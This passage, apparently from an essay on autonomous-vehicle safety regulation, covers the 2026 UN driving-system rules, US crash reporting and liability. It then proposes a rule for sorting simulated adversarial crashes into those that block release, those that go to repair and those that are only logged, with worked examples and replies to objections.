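The United Nations rules are at an intermediate stage. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted identical requirements under two international agreements, according to AFP's report in The Korea Herald, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. More than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement voted, all in favor. Thirteen countries, including the United States, Canada and China, voted to add the rules to the 1998 agreement.

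The rules did not come into force when the forum adopted them. For the 1958 agreement, the United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft regulation, provisionally numbered 185, on 30 July 2026. The regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, so the earliest it could do so is the end of January 2027. Under the 1998 agreement, each country decides whether to bring the rules into its own law.

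*UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) gives the draft's central principle that a system must be free from unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, quotes two other requirements. The system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and if a collision is unavoidable, the system must aim to reduce its severity.

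The three requirements cover both sides of the dispute, since the rule against causing collisions concerns the vehicle's own conduct and the other two extend to emergencies that someone else starts. The draft sets no numerical limits. Instead, manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also monitor the vehicles in service and show that their simulations are credible. The FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the rules a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*.

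The United States has no comparable federal approval scheme. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply with safety standards, and Sidley noted in March 2026 that there was still no federal regulation specific to automated driving systems. NHTSA instead relies on crash reports, defect investigations and recalls.

NHTSA's reporting order, Standing General Order 2021-01, covers crashes regardless of who caused them. As amended in 2025, it requires a report within five days when an automated vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist or is involved in another serious crash. Waymo filed its report on the Santa Monica collision five days after it happened. The order also covers crashes in which the automated vehicle's braking or steering contributed to someone else's impact, even if the automated vehicle itself touched nothing, so it can include a needless stop that leads the cars behind to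 collide.

Independent researchers cannot read all of the reports in full. Parashar and Fan started with 2,295 crashes and had to discard 384, about one in six, because the written descriptions were redacted.

Courts decide liability for crashes separately from the decision to deploy. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose treating a system's predictions as a proxy for foresight and its safety design as a proxy for the standard of care, so that a court could trace responsibility to the companies and people behind the system. A developer's record of generated crashes could be relevant evidence, particularly if it showed that the company knew about a danger and didn't fix it.

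### A rule for generated crashes

A workable rule sorts crashes into those that block release, those that go to repair and those that the developer only logs. Before the adversarial search, the tester sets the range of situations the vehicle must handle, the reference drivers and the threshold for serious injury. After the search, the tester removes crashes that could happen only in a simulator and groups the rest by cause. Each group gets the most serious decision that applies to any crash in it.

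**Block release** if any of these holds:

- All the chosen reference drivers avoid the crash, the situation is within the test range, and the impact reaches the serious-injury threshold. The same applies if it reaches the threshold when the tester reruns the defect at a higher speed that the vehicle could meet on its roads.
- A reference driver crashes too, but only the policy's impact reaches the threshold.
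- The vehicle moves off when a person may be underneath it, or breaks a traffic rule that protects people it may not see.
- The estimated injury rate in ordinary traffic, including crashes that others cause, is higher than that of human drivers on the same roads.

A crash belongs in the **Repair** category if better driving would have prevented it or made it less severe, but it meets none of the conditions for blocking deployment. This includes crashes on which the reference drivers disagree, crashes outside the test range, and crashes that only a faster-than-human response could have avoided.

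Evaluators should log a crash if no search or substitute driver finds a way to avoid it or reduce the harm. The crash still counts in the risk estimate, weighted by how often such situations occur.

| Generated crash | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-in at 20 m; the policy does nothing | Block | Both UN reference drivers avoid it, and the same defect at a closing speed of 30 m/s gives a 17.6% risk of serious injury |
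| Cut-in at 12 m; the policy brakes like the Japanese driver and still hits the car | Repair | The fuzzy driver avoids it and the Japanese driver does not |
| Cut-in at 3.5 m; the policy brakes at once at 8 m/s², with no room to steer | Log | No driving from that moment could do better |
| Needless stop; the car behind hits the ego vehicle at 6.9 m/s | Repair | The fault rule clears the policy, but a driver who kept going would not have been hit |
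| Another car throws a pedestrian into the ego vehicle's path; it stops and then drives on | Block | The movement after the impact is the policy's own |

The needless stop would block release if it happened often enough to push the total injury rate above the human rate. Autoware.Universe has an estimated crash rate about 1,000 times the average human driver's, so it would almost certainly fail the last blocking condition.

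### Objections to the rule

A long enough search may find a blocking crash in any policy, so the rule seems to punish developers who search harder. The test range limits this problem, because crashes in very rare situations can only lead to repairs, not block deployment. But what counts as rare depends on the size of the fleet. A cut-in that happens once per million kilometres would have occurred about 435 times in Waymo's 270 million miles. The tester should therefore set the limit of the range by how often the whole fleet would meet a situation. A regulator or outside evaluator should set the minimum search effort.

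Delaying the release of a safe vehicle can also lead to deaths. If Waymo's figures are right, human drivers would have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, and its vehicles have about 3.1 fewer. A defect that added one injury crash per million miles would be serious, but the vehicles would still have fewer injury crashes than human drivers. If only the number of injuries mattered, releasing them would be the better choice.

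This argument is strongest for a company's first release in a city. For a software update, the choice is usually between the new version and the one already on the road, so blocking the update does not mean that people drive instead. The company can keep running the older version unless that version has the same defect. It can also limit the release to places where the defect does not matter, for instance by keeping a vehicle off motorways if it handles high closing speeds badly.

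The rule also holds vehicles to the standard of a careful driver, although matching an average driver might be enough to reduce harm. The UK's two legal aims reflect the same tension. I would apply the careful-driver standard to individual defects, because a developer can repair a known defect, and the average-driver standard to the overall rate, which also depends on what other people do.

Li and colleagues tested eight open-source driving systems and found that, for most of them, passing a difficult test did not guarantee passing an easier one. A system repaired to survive the cut-in at 12 m could therefore fail the one at 20 m. After each repair, the tester has to rerun the crashes that led to it, easier versions of them, and a sample of ordinary driving.

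A developer can also manipulate the categories. Choosing a reference driver with slow reactions can move crashes from "block" to "repair", and describing an adversary as an attacker can excuse a failure that a careless driver could also provoke. Publishing these choices before the search makes this harder. An outside evaluator could then check a random sample of the crashes that did not block release, since a developer would gain the most from mislabeling those.
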